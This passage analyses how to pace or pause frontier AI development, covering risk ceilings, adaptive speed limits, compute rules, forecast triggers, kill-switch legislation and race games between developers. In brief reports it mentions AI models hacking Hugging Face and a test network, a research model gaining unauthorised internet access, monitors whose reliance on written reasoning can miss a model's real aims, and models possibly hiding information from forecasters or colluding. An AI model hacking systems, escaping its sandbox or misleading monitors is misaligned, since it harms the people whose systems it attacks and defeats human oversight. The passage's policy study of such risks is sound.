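| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5, as published | 0.28% |

The models also treat death differently. For Bostrom, the main benefit of superintelligence is saving people who would otherwise die within decades. Growiec and Prettner's planner adds up the welfare of humanity as a whole. Humanity continues without AI even though individuals die, so the only benefit of AI in their model is greater wealth. If AI could also cure diseases, their planner would have a reason to accept more risk. As Bostrom notes, Jones's planner accepts much more risk when AI can reduce death rates.

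Growiec and Prettner's model uses a 3 percent discount rate, which gives welfare a century from now about 5 percent of the weight of welfare today. At that rate, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the AI takeover with a coefficient of 1, or at least 196 years after it with a coefficient of 1.5. A discount rate of 0.2 percent gives the future more weight. With a coefficient of 1.5, this lowers the limit for immediate extinction to 0.08 percent, because extinction destroys more. With a coefficient of 1, it raises the limit to 88 percent, because the later benefits of rapid growth count for more.

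These differences have less effect on the length of a delay when safety research reduces risk quickly. Suppose that the initial risk is 75 percent and falls by 64 percent a year, the rate implied by Gan's scenario. Bostrom's undiscounted formula gives a wait of 3.4 years before launch, while meeting Growiec and Prettner's published limit takes about 5.4 years. If risk falls by only 10 percent a year, the waits are 13 and 53 years. People with very different values can therefore agree on the next few years of delay if safety research is productive, but if it is slow, the waits they favor will differ by decades.

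## Speed limits, risk ceilings and triggers for stopping

The analysis so far assumes that a single decision-maker chooses both the pace of development and the precautions. In practice, companies set the pace, and a regulator that wants to change it usually knows less about the next model than the companies do. A company may also be too willing to take risks, because other people would suffer most of the harm.

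Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the next model has a 20 percent chance of being beyond the danger threshold, and that a safe release is worth 10 units to society and a catastrophe is worth −100. Society should want the release only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. But a company that receives the full benefit and bears only a fifth of the harm would release the model at any chance below 33 percent.

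A tax of 7.3 units on the release would lower this company's limit to 9 percent, but to set the tax, the regulator has to know how much of the harm the company bears. If the company bears none, the same tax lets it go ahead at any chance of harm up to 27 percent, including the present 20 percent, at which society expects to lose 12 units. A direct limit on how far the company may go avoids this problem, because it works whatever the company would be willing to pay.

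### A speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for the regulatory rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows and however little of the harm it bears. In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a company can raise its level but never lower it. The company knows everything the regulator knows, and perhaps more. People learn by doing, because each advance produces evidence, but this risks irreversibly raising the level of a harmful technology. They also learn by waiting, because some evidence appears only with time, but this postpones any benefits.

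The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only its own information to work out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself, and forbids the company to go beyond that path. It charges no tax below the limit and revises the limit when new evidence arrives.

Suppose that in a year the regulator will have the result of a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. The speed limit forbids the release this year but permits it next year if the test raises no alarm, which has a 76 percent chance of happening. A release permitted after the test has an expected value of 4.2 units, so the speed limit is worth 3.2 units on average, ignoring any loss from the delay. A permanent ban would be worth zero, and permitting the release immediately would be worth −12 units.

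In the running example, the threshold lies anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and at first neither testing nor waiting revealed anything. The regulator's own best path was then a single jump to 0.5, so the speed limit would amount to a fixed cap at that level. Limiting the rate of advance makes sense only if passing time provides information or protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result also holds when time makes a harmful technology safer, for instance through safety research.

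The proof of the guarantee has two steps. First, if the company knows nothing more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The second, harder step is to show that a better-informed company never makes the result worse. Under the speed limit, such a company can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, which it does when it has bad news or wants to wait for more news before taking a step it can't reverse. The company gives harm less weight relative to benefits than society does, so a reason that persuades it to hold back would persuade society too.

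In the example, if the company knows exactly which models are dangerous, it will withhold them, and the expected value of a permitted release rises from 4.2 to 9.5 units. With less precise knowledge, the company may still release some models that society would withhold if it knew what the company knows. But the regulator would have permitted those releases anyway, so the expected value can't fall below 4.2.

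### Why a regulator would keep to it

A rule is of little use if the regulator will later want to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not switch to a new rule that does at least as well against every possible company and better against some. A permanent ban on any company that broke the limit would not be time-consistent, because it would later block advances that had become safe enough.

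A reward for advancing would fail too. If the regulator refunded part of a licence fee at each new level, a company with mildly bad news might continue just to collect the refund, and the regulator would do better to cancel it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best worst-case result.

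This worst case covers what the company might know and want, but not the regulator's mistakes. A regulator that mistakes a 20 percent danger for a 5 percent one will permit the release. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they also wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

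### Quotas and learning from adoption

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) found a similar rule for the case where all learning is learning by doing. The company pays a fixed fee to take part, then advances without further tax until it reaches a hard quota. This model includes the fee because its regulator counts tax revenue as a benefit, whereas in the 2026 model taxes matter only through their effect on the company.

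The quota guards against "weak optimism", when a company is confident enough to continue but society, with the same beliefs, would stop. Suppose the regulator instead taxes each advance at a constant rate. In the worst case, the company learns nothing for a while, and then each step without a disaster makes it just confident enough to take another. As in Keller and Rady's model of breakdowns, confidence grows when nothing goes wrong, but here it doesn't grow enough for society to want to continue. Without a quota, society's expected loss can grow without limit.

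Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new products within set limits before all the normal rules apply. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its own beliefs change.

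Koh and Sanguanmoo describe two earlier models that make different assumptions about learning. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that everyone learns about a technology's harms over time, whatever anyone does, while Joshua Gans assumes that people learn only if somebody adopts it. Delay therefore brings no information in Gans's model, which makes some early use more attractive. In both models, companies have no private information.

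Gans also considers liability, which makes a company pay after it has caused harm. Liability can discourage moderate harms without a regulator having to predict them, but it can't discourage extinction in the same way because nobody would be left to collect damages.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

Under an adaptive speed limit, nobody can say in advance how long development will take. Gan studies a regulator that must promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for development before it knows how productive safety research is. In the scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than at full speed. The 12 months come from an estimate by Lifland and colleagues of how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted.

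At the productivity Gan assumes, the minimum learning time is 17.2 months, well within the 30 that the deadline allows (18 at full speed and 12 of delay). But the minimum exceeds 30 months if productivity is below 57% of the assumed value. Unless a regulator can rule out productivity that low, no rule can guarantee both promises.

To keep both promises, Gan has the lab put all its compute into safety research for 12 months and pause development entirely. The lab then follows the full-speed development path a year late. By then, that path takes only an eighth of the lab's compute, and safety research gets the rest.

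Because the replay adds step hazard, the lab needs 4.74 of safety knowledge instead of 4.05. If productivity is 0.69 times the assumed value, the lab gains 1.96 in the first year and 2.78 during the replay, which is just enough. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed value, nobody knows whether some other policy could keep both promises.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
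|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then give all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69, 2% at 1 | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then give 40% of compute to safety | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% | 52% |
| Learn for 12 months, then give 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 4.7% | 51% |

All three policies leave far less risk than the 75 percent at full speed. But under the safest one, customers get nothing for 30 months, so the lab would have to survive that long without sales. If better evidence about safety research let the regulator rule out any productivity below the assumed value, it could choose the second policy and still keep the guarantee, reducing the five-year loss from 13 to 4.1 percent.

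The guarantee is more fragile if early research loses its value. If all the early knowledge survives, a lab that learns first needs about 1.2 times the theoretical minimum productivity. If half of that knowledge is lost by the time the lab reaches the final model, the lab needs 2.2 times the minimum.

A monthly ceiling also allows a high total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month, sustained for 30 months, would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The policies in the table carry much less risk because their hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator that cares about the total could instead cap the cumulative hazard.

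### Rules about compute

Lifland and colleagues also propose rules that don't require measuring hazard. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Compute floors would reserve perhaps 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A lag would bar companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research.

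A company could still get around these rules by having an outside customer generate training data and then buying it back, so Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

A risk ceiling fixes the hazard but leaves the dates of development uncertain, while rules about compute do the reverse. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Compute floors delay it by 12 months in all three cases.

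Gan also compares the rules under ten versions of how safety research might work, adjusting each rule to cause a year's delay.

| Rule | Effect on the chance of catastrophe | What the regulator has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Falls by 15 to 71 points | How companies classify their compute, and whether they publish their safety research |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 points | That capability research stops and safety compute does safety research |
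| Hazard ceiling | Between a rise of 24 points and a fall of 74 | The hazard itself |
| Lag on models used for research | Between a rise of 12 points and a fall of 36 | Which models do the research |

The ceiling and the lag can backfire because they add time mainly near the end, when state hazard is highest. Lifland and colleagues still want to slow down at that stage, and they criticize constant compute shares for adding most of the extra time at lower capability levels.

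As with the timing of a pause, the answer depends on how fast safety research improves and how well early findings carry over. A regulator that doesn't know this has reason to start with compute floors or an early pause for safety research, which reduced the risk in all ten versions. But floors raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing.

### Triggers based on risk and forecasts

Another approach is to let companies continue until a particular warning sign appears. OpenAI's safety framework already includes such a trigger. According to Fortune (2026), the company has promised that if a model reaches the Critical level, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment is voluntary and applies only once a model has the dangerous ability.

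Lifland and colleagues would rather limit the risk directly, for example to 1 percent per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the limit would apply to a weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the limit by slowing down, withdrawing a misaligned model, or choosing a safer design that costs more to run, so it would have a reason to find the cheapest way of reducing risk.

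Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. If three companies each run a 1 percent monthly risk, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent over 18 months and 59 percent over 30. If slower development takes 30 months, the monthly limit has to fall to about 0.6 percent to keep the total near the 40 percent that Lifland and colleagues think achievable.

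The limit works only if the risk estimates are accurate. If assessors consistently report half the true risk, the 42 percent becomes 66 percent. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. Existing outside assessments of AI companies, such as METR's, don't yet quantify the risk.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI models make the estimates. A public agency or its contractor would give several forecasting models read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading company. The models would run in secure environments without outside network access and release only their forecasts, plus sealed explanations for the regulator.

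Each forecast has to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. One of Abaluck's example questions is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a GPT-7 before June 2028 without better biological safeguards. Development pauses if the forecast probability rises above a set level. It can resume once the probability forecast on the assumption that development continues has stayed low enough for a fixed period.

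The condition for resuming gives companies a reason to make progress on safety during the pause. If they make none, the forecast may never fall and the pause could become permanent. Abaluck leaves the trigger level open but says that a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action.

AI models may not yet forecast well enough. Abaluck finds that the best models are improving but are still only about as accurate as the median member of the public, and less accurate than superforecasters. He would therefore test them first on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, and supplement their forecasts with superforecasters'. These tests can show whether inside information helps, but they are less informative about very rare events. If the models gave 100 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each and none of them happened,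 the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

Companies or the models being judged might also hide information from the forecasting models. Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for companies that conceal information, and using forecasting models from different developers to make collusion harder.

The rules differ mainly in how much foresight they need.

| Rule | What foresight has to provide |
|---|---|
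| Compute shares | Records of how companies use compute, but no estimate of danger |
| Adaptive speed limit | A measure of capability and an up-to-date estimate of how dangerous the next level is |
| Capability trigger | A test that detects the ability in time, and a judgment about which abilities are dangerous |
| Limit on monthly risk | An estimate of each company's total risk |
| Insider forecasts | Accurate probabilities for rare events, months in advance |

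A regulator with little foresight can therefore start with compute shares and move to risk limits as its estimates improve. Lifland and colleagues recommend roughly this order.

### Brakes in use in 2026

AI companies have already slowed their own development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a type of training that rewards good results) on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and did smaller runs first. Many other Astra workloads also had to wait until they met new security requirements, and OpenAI prioritized safety research among them.

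In September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its training. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

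Someone has to give that order first. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This can therefore take about an hour, a fifth of the time GPT-6.2 Astra needed to break into the Zero Energy test network. The monitors also rely partly on models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect a model's real aims (Fortune, 2026).

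These brakes stop individual training runs inside one company. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow the whole industry, in case the world needs them. It didn't ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI has also promised to support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

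In July, two members of the US Congress proposed a more limited measure, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting two other senior officials.

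Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that officials could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action its developer didn't intend. This trigger applies only after something has gone wrong, so it could limit the damage from survivable misbehavior but would come too late if the first such action were catastrophic. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers who want kill switches haven't made clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when their use would be justified.

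The Institute for Progress, a think tank, doubts that the idea of "pacing" is clear enough yet to guide policy. It warns against slowing AI lightly, because faster progress could bring economic growth and cures for diseases. It also finds only limited evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's tests suggested that capability grew faster with its Mythos models, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

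The institute nevertheless wants the government to work out now which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. Capability could still grow much faster than it does today.

### The cost of having brakes and the cost of using them

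People who disagree about whether to slow AI development can still agree to build the capacity to slow it. The cost of building that capacity is fairly certain, and society pays it even if nobody ever uses the capacity. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main centre for AI testing. Actually slowing development is likely to mean a far greater loss, because it delays AI's benefits.

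In the risky release example, a company that goes ahead regardless causes society an expected loss of 12 units. A test alone doesn't change that. A brake alone raises the expected value to zero by blocking the release, but it also gives up 8 units of expected benefit from models that would have been safe. With both, the expected value is 3.2 units. The brake then stops only 24 models in 100, 8 of them safe, which reduces the expected benefit lost to 0.8 units. If the test already exists, building the brake is worthwhile at any cost up to 15.2 units, even though it will often go unused.

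Preparation can also make slowing down or pausing AI development less disruptive. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. An international pause would be harder. Without better ways to check what data centres are doing, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips. If they had already adapted those chips to run existing models but not train new ones, customers could keep using AI during the pause. The Institute for Progress warns that if serious harm came before anyone had prepared, public pressure might lead to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

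But a government that can stop any AI system could stop one for political reasons. The Institute for Progress therefore opposes new regulatory powers that are likely to be abused. Lifland and colleagues say compute limits are harder to abuse than risk assessments because they apply equally to every leading company and make favouritism easier to detect. They recommend trials of all their proposals now, especially a 5 to 20 percent minimum for safety research, which would bring some benefit even if nobody needed the stronger restrictions.

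## When several developers face the same hazard

A country's rules bind its own companies but not their competitors abroad, and where no rule applies, each developer decides how fast to go. A developer keeps most of what it gains by advancing, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. Its rivals also learn from its progress without having to go first, because a level of capability that one developer has reached safely looks safer to the others.

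The ability to slow down loses much of its value if a rival won't stop. Safety research becomes more valuable if rivals use it too. Early warning can help developers agree to stop, but it can also prompt them to speed up.

### Sharing one reservoir

In Diekert's model of a coastal reservoir, several users start with equal shares of the water use known to be safe. Anyone can take more, but if total use crosses an unknown threshold, the reservoir is ruined for everyone. A user who takes more keeps the extra water for one period. If the reservoir survives, all users then share the larger safe amount equally.

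The extra water is a private gain and the added risk is shared, so each user is tempted to take too much. The knowledge that a higher level is safe is also shared, which works in the other direction, because no user counts its value to the others. In Diekert's worked example, the one in which a single owner should jump from 0.2 to 0.4, the temptation wins. Diekert's formulas give these results for users who start at a safe total of 0.2:

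| Number of users | Total use after one step | Chance of ruin | Level at which users can agree to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 33% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 58% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.64 |

The best total for the group is 0.40 in every row. The table shows what Diekert calls the "cautious" equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. There is always an "aggressive" equilibrium too, in which everyone takes as much as possible at once, because holding back saves nothing if the others are about to ruin the reservoir. For ten users starting at 0.2, the two equilibria are the same.

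Above the levels in the last column, fear of the threshold is enough to restrain everyone. Ten users who start at 0.7 will each stay there as long as the others do, even without a treaty or inspector, and staying is also best for the group. This restraint is fairly robust. In Diekert's example with ten users, caution is the better choice across a wide range of starting levels, even for someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will take as much as they can.

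AI differs from the reservoir in two ways. The danger probably depends more on the most capable system than on all systems combined, so a developer that only catches up with a level already proved safe may add little new risk. But the winner of an AI race might keep its advantage for years, not just one period, which would make advancing more tempting than the table shows.

### Why an uncertain threshold weakens agreement

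*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) studies countries that will cross a catastrophic threshold unless they make costly emission cuts. If they know exactly how large the cuts must be, and the catastrophe is bad enough, each country will do its share as long as the others do, because falling even slightly short would bring on the whole catastrophe. A treaty then only has to help countries settle on the same plan.

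If the location is uncertain, a small shortfall raises the risk only a little. Each country is then tempted to cut slightly less, so a treaty needs some way to punish those that do. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect in the model, because countries act on the average loss.

Barrett gives an example with 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units of total cuts. The table shows how large each country's loss from catastrophe must be before eliminating the risk is worthwhile for the group, and before each country will do its part without enforcement.

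| Where the threshold lies | Loss needed for the group | Loss needed without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from Barrett's formula for a country's best choice. Barrett's own table has much higher values (8,703 and 9,923), which don't fit that formula. With either set, uncertainty hardly changes what the group should do but makes cooperation without enforcement much harder.

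Diekert is more optimistic than Barrett because users of the reservoir can stay at a level that has already proved safe, whereas Barrett's countries have no such level. If staying at the current level of capability is safe, AI developers are in the same position as the reservoir users and could agree to stay there without knowing where the threshold lies. An agreement to advance up to some limit requires much more foresight, because developers have to agree on where to set it.

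### Testing the prediction with money

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a test of the theory on 500 students in Germany. Groups of ten bought chips for a common pool. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, so the group's 100 cheap chips were not enough. Players announced non-binding pledges before buying.

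A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the lost €0.05. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, the missing chip adds a 10 percent chance of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so the player should buy it. With a range of 20 chips, the expected cost is only €0.75, so the player should keep the money. Buying the chip is worthwhile when the range is below 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 saving.

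| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 treatment had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. In the three treatments with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, at 7 percent. Cooperation therefore failed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicted.

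These groups knew the range from the start, but real warnings arrive after people have begun to act. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed over ten rounds, and each member had $40 to spend. Some groups knew that they needed $120 in total. Others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

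| What groups knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions, but with only ten groups per treatment, the rise in the success rate from 30 to 70 percent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although this was just $22 a player.

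A warning may also show that the task is harder than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. Halfway through, some groups learned that the expected threshold had risen from 100 to 150 tokens, out of the 200 they had between them. They contributed much more from then on, but only 28 percent of groups reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36 percent after a very precise one. The figure was also 28 percent among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start. Even among groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150, only 64 percent reached it.

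### What foresight can do for an agreement

In these games, foresight can make restraint worthwhile for each participant, so an agreement needs less policing. A single decision-maker would not see this benefit. It appears suddenly as uncertainty shrinks. In the chip game, research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have changed almost nothing, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 would have rescued many groups.

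How precise a warning must be depends on the stakes. If players had stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been at 31.6 chips, and the theory would have predicted cooperation in every treatment except the widest. Developers would lose everything in an extinction, so fear of it could in principle restrain rivals who have only a vague idea of where the threshold is.

But that requires them to believe the threshold exists, and everyone in the experiments knew it did. If players had thought there was only an even chance that it existed, the dividing line would have dropped to 7.9 chips, and even a range of 145 to 155 would have been too wide. For AI, evidence that convinces sceptics may therefore help an agreement more than a sharper estimate for people who are already worried.

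If the parties to an agreement cannot wait for such evidence, they need enforcement that works wherever the threshold is. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Limits on computing power could play a similar role for AI if countries that control the supply of chips made access conditional on compliance.

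### When a race is a stag hunt

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes a common argument for racing, "if we don't build it, they will." In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side wants to race only if the other does. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

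In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence and the rival doesn't, 60 percent if the rival builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. To turn this into a game, suppose that extinction is worth 0 to your country, a world it leads is worth 1, a world the rival leads is worth 0.5, and the shared world that follows if neither rushes is worth 0.75. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

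| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Your country rushes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Your country does better to rush if the rival rushes and to hold back if the rival holds back. If the rival sees the race the same way, this is a stag hunt. Holding back is the better choice once the chance that the rival will hold back exceeds 46 percent. Carlsmith warns that expectations can be self-fulfilling here, since a country that assumes its rival will race gives that rival a reason to do so.

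Small changes to the example turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma, in which your country would rush even against a rival that held back. This happens if your country values a world led by the rival at less than a ninth of one it leads itself, with the shared world still halfway between. It also happens if, with the original values, slowing down together doesn't bring the risk below 33 percent, so a pause without productive safety research may not hold.

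The incentives can also be better than in a stag hunt. Suppose the two projects fail independently, so that if both rush, humanity survives only if both succeed, which has a 20 percent chance. If one project rushes, rushing too is then worth 0.15 to the other, less than the 0.2 from holding back. Carlsmith notes that slowing down is then the only rational outcome.

False beliefs about the risk can ruin all of this. A country that thinks rushing carries only a 10 percent risk would expect a payoff of 0.9 from rushing alone, but only 0.75 from a joint slowdown, even if the slowdown removed the danger completely. Carlsmith points out that such a country fits neither game, because it wouldn't want a mutual slowdown.

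### Races between companies

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for two companies that adjust their speed continuously. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies face a common disaster whose hazard rate rises with the gap. The outcome depends on how high the risk is, how fast safety advances, and how much the companies earn along the way. Only racing is possible when these are low, only pacing is possible when they are high, and either can happen in between.

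Higher earnings favour restraint because a company with large profits has more to lose in a disaster, just as valuable safe ground discouraged a single developer from experimenting. Faster safety progress presumably helps because it shortens the companies' wait. Steering can therefore make it easier for companies to agree to slow down, as well as reducing the hazard directly.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how competition affects the way companies divide resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. In the model, if the industry's resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though they expect achieving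 AGI to do them more harm than good. A company might continue partly because quitting would not protect it from the others.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.

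### Information that makes a race worse

Evidence that the danger is real usually supports restraint. The effect of information about who is ahead is less predictable. Suppose the added danger from rushing is equivalent to a loss of 10 units for a developer. If the race is close, rushing also turns defeat into victory, a gain of 15 units. Otherwise, it doesn't change who wins. A developer that sees an even chance of a close race expects to gain 7.5 units from rushing, which is less than the 10 it would lose, so it holds back. If it then learns that the race is close, it rushes. Publishing the developers' positions would therefore cause a rush half the time, whereas without publication there would be none.

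If winning is worth 25 units more, the same information about relative position reduces the danger. The uninformed developer expects to gain 12.5 units and always rushes, while the informed one rushes only when the race is close. This information does the most harm when uncertainty was keeping developers from rushing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* supports the idea that close races are more dangerous. In its model of two states, each state's fear that the other will gain a first-mover advantage is strongest when they are nearly even, and this fear can force them into a race that both expect to end badly. A state with a clear lead may choose to pause if it fears catastrophe.

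Reassuring news about the danger can also start a race. If a test shows that the loss from rushing is 5 units instead of 10, the developer that expected to gain 7.5 will now rush. That may be the right decision for the developer, but society may still lose because the developer bears only part of the harm.

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their internal capabilities for a time before deployment. A company that can't see whether its rival is cheating has less reason to cooperate. *Racing to Ruin (2026)* describes a related problem in which, when risk is high, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When companies can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the others will stop first.

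These results are consistent if we distinguish developers that have an agreement from those that don't. Information about capabilities lets the parties to an agreement catch violations early, but without an agreement, developers may learn only that the race is close. Inspectors who check for violations without publishing a ranking could provide much of the early detection and avoid some of the harm of revealing a close race. Evidence of danger, by contrast, is usually worth sharing with rivals even without an agreement.

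### Spending a lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down without anyone's cooperation. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The slowdown can last only as long as the lead, which may be short if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to have a lead to burn.

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with compute moved from capabilities to safety research, cut the risk from 75 to 15 percent. By the same equations, a lab with only a six-month lead could use it to pause and cut the risk posed by its own systems to 37 percent, and a lab with a three-month lead could cut it to 55 percent.

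But the rival's systems are dangerous too. Suppose a rival one year behind also carries a 75 percent risk and fails independently.

| What the leader does | Chance that either causes catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 94% |
| Spends its 12-month lead and keeps its findings secret | 79% |
| Spends its 12-month lead and shares findings that work equally well for the rival | 27% |

Most of the benefit of the pause therefore depends on the leader sharing what it learns. Safety methods are much better to share than capability research, but some findings will help with both, and sharing those could shorten the lead that made the pause possible.

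A developer without a lead can still drop out of the race. Carlsmith lists several reasons to do so, including refusing to be the one who destroys humanity even if somebody else would do it anyway. The companies that remain still pose the danger. A developer that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research for everyone, but its own systems will fall behind the most advanced ones, which may be the ones that most need studying.

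### The risks of restraining everyone

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks collective restraint is worth a serious effort because unilateral restraint is limited. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country than about restraint between countries, because governments already exist to solve problems of this kind and there is no equivalent authority above them. Still, he is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation. Between countries, treaties, inspections and export controls could help, and countries might even deliberately build data centres that are easy to attack if cooperation breaks down.

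One of Carlsmith's main worries is concentrated power. A complete shutdown would be the simplest rule to describe, but it would also stop the safety research that a pause is meant to make time for. If that research is allowed to continue, somebody has to decide who may work with powerful AI and when development can resume, which tends to concentrate development in a few hands. Carlsmith doubts that a body with the powers of a world government would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the danger from misaligned AI.

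The other risk is that democracies may unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes, for instance by slowing down while those regimes continue. In the two-country example, holding back while the rival rushed gave the worst result, 0.2. Verification reduces this risk, but more intrusive verification may give more power to whoever runs it. Carlsmith also mentions that badly designed restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

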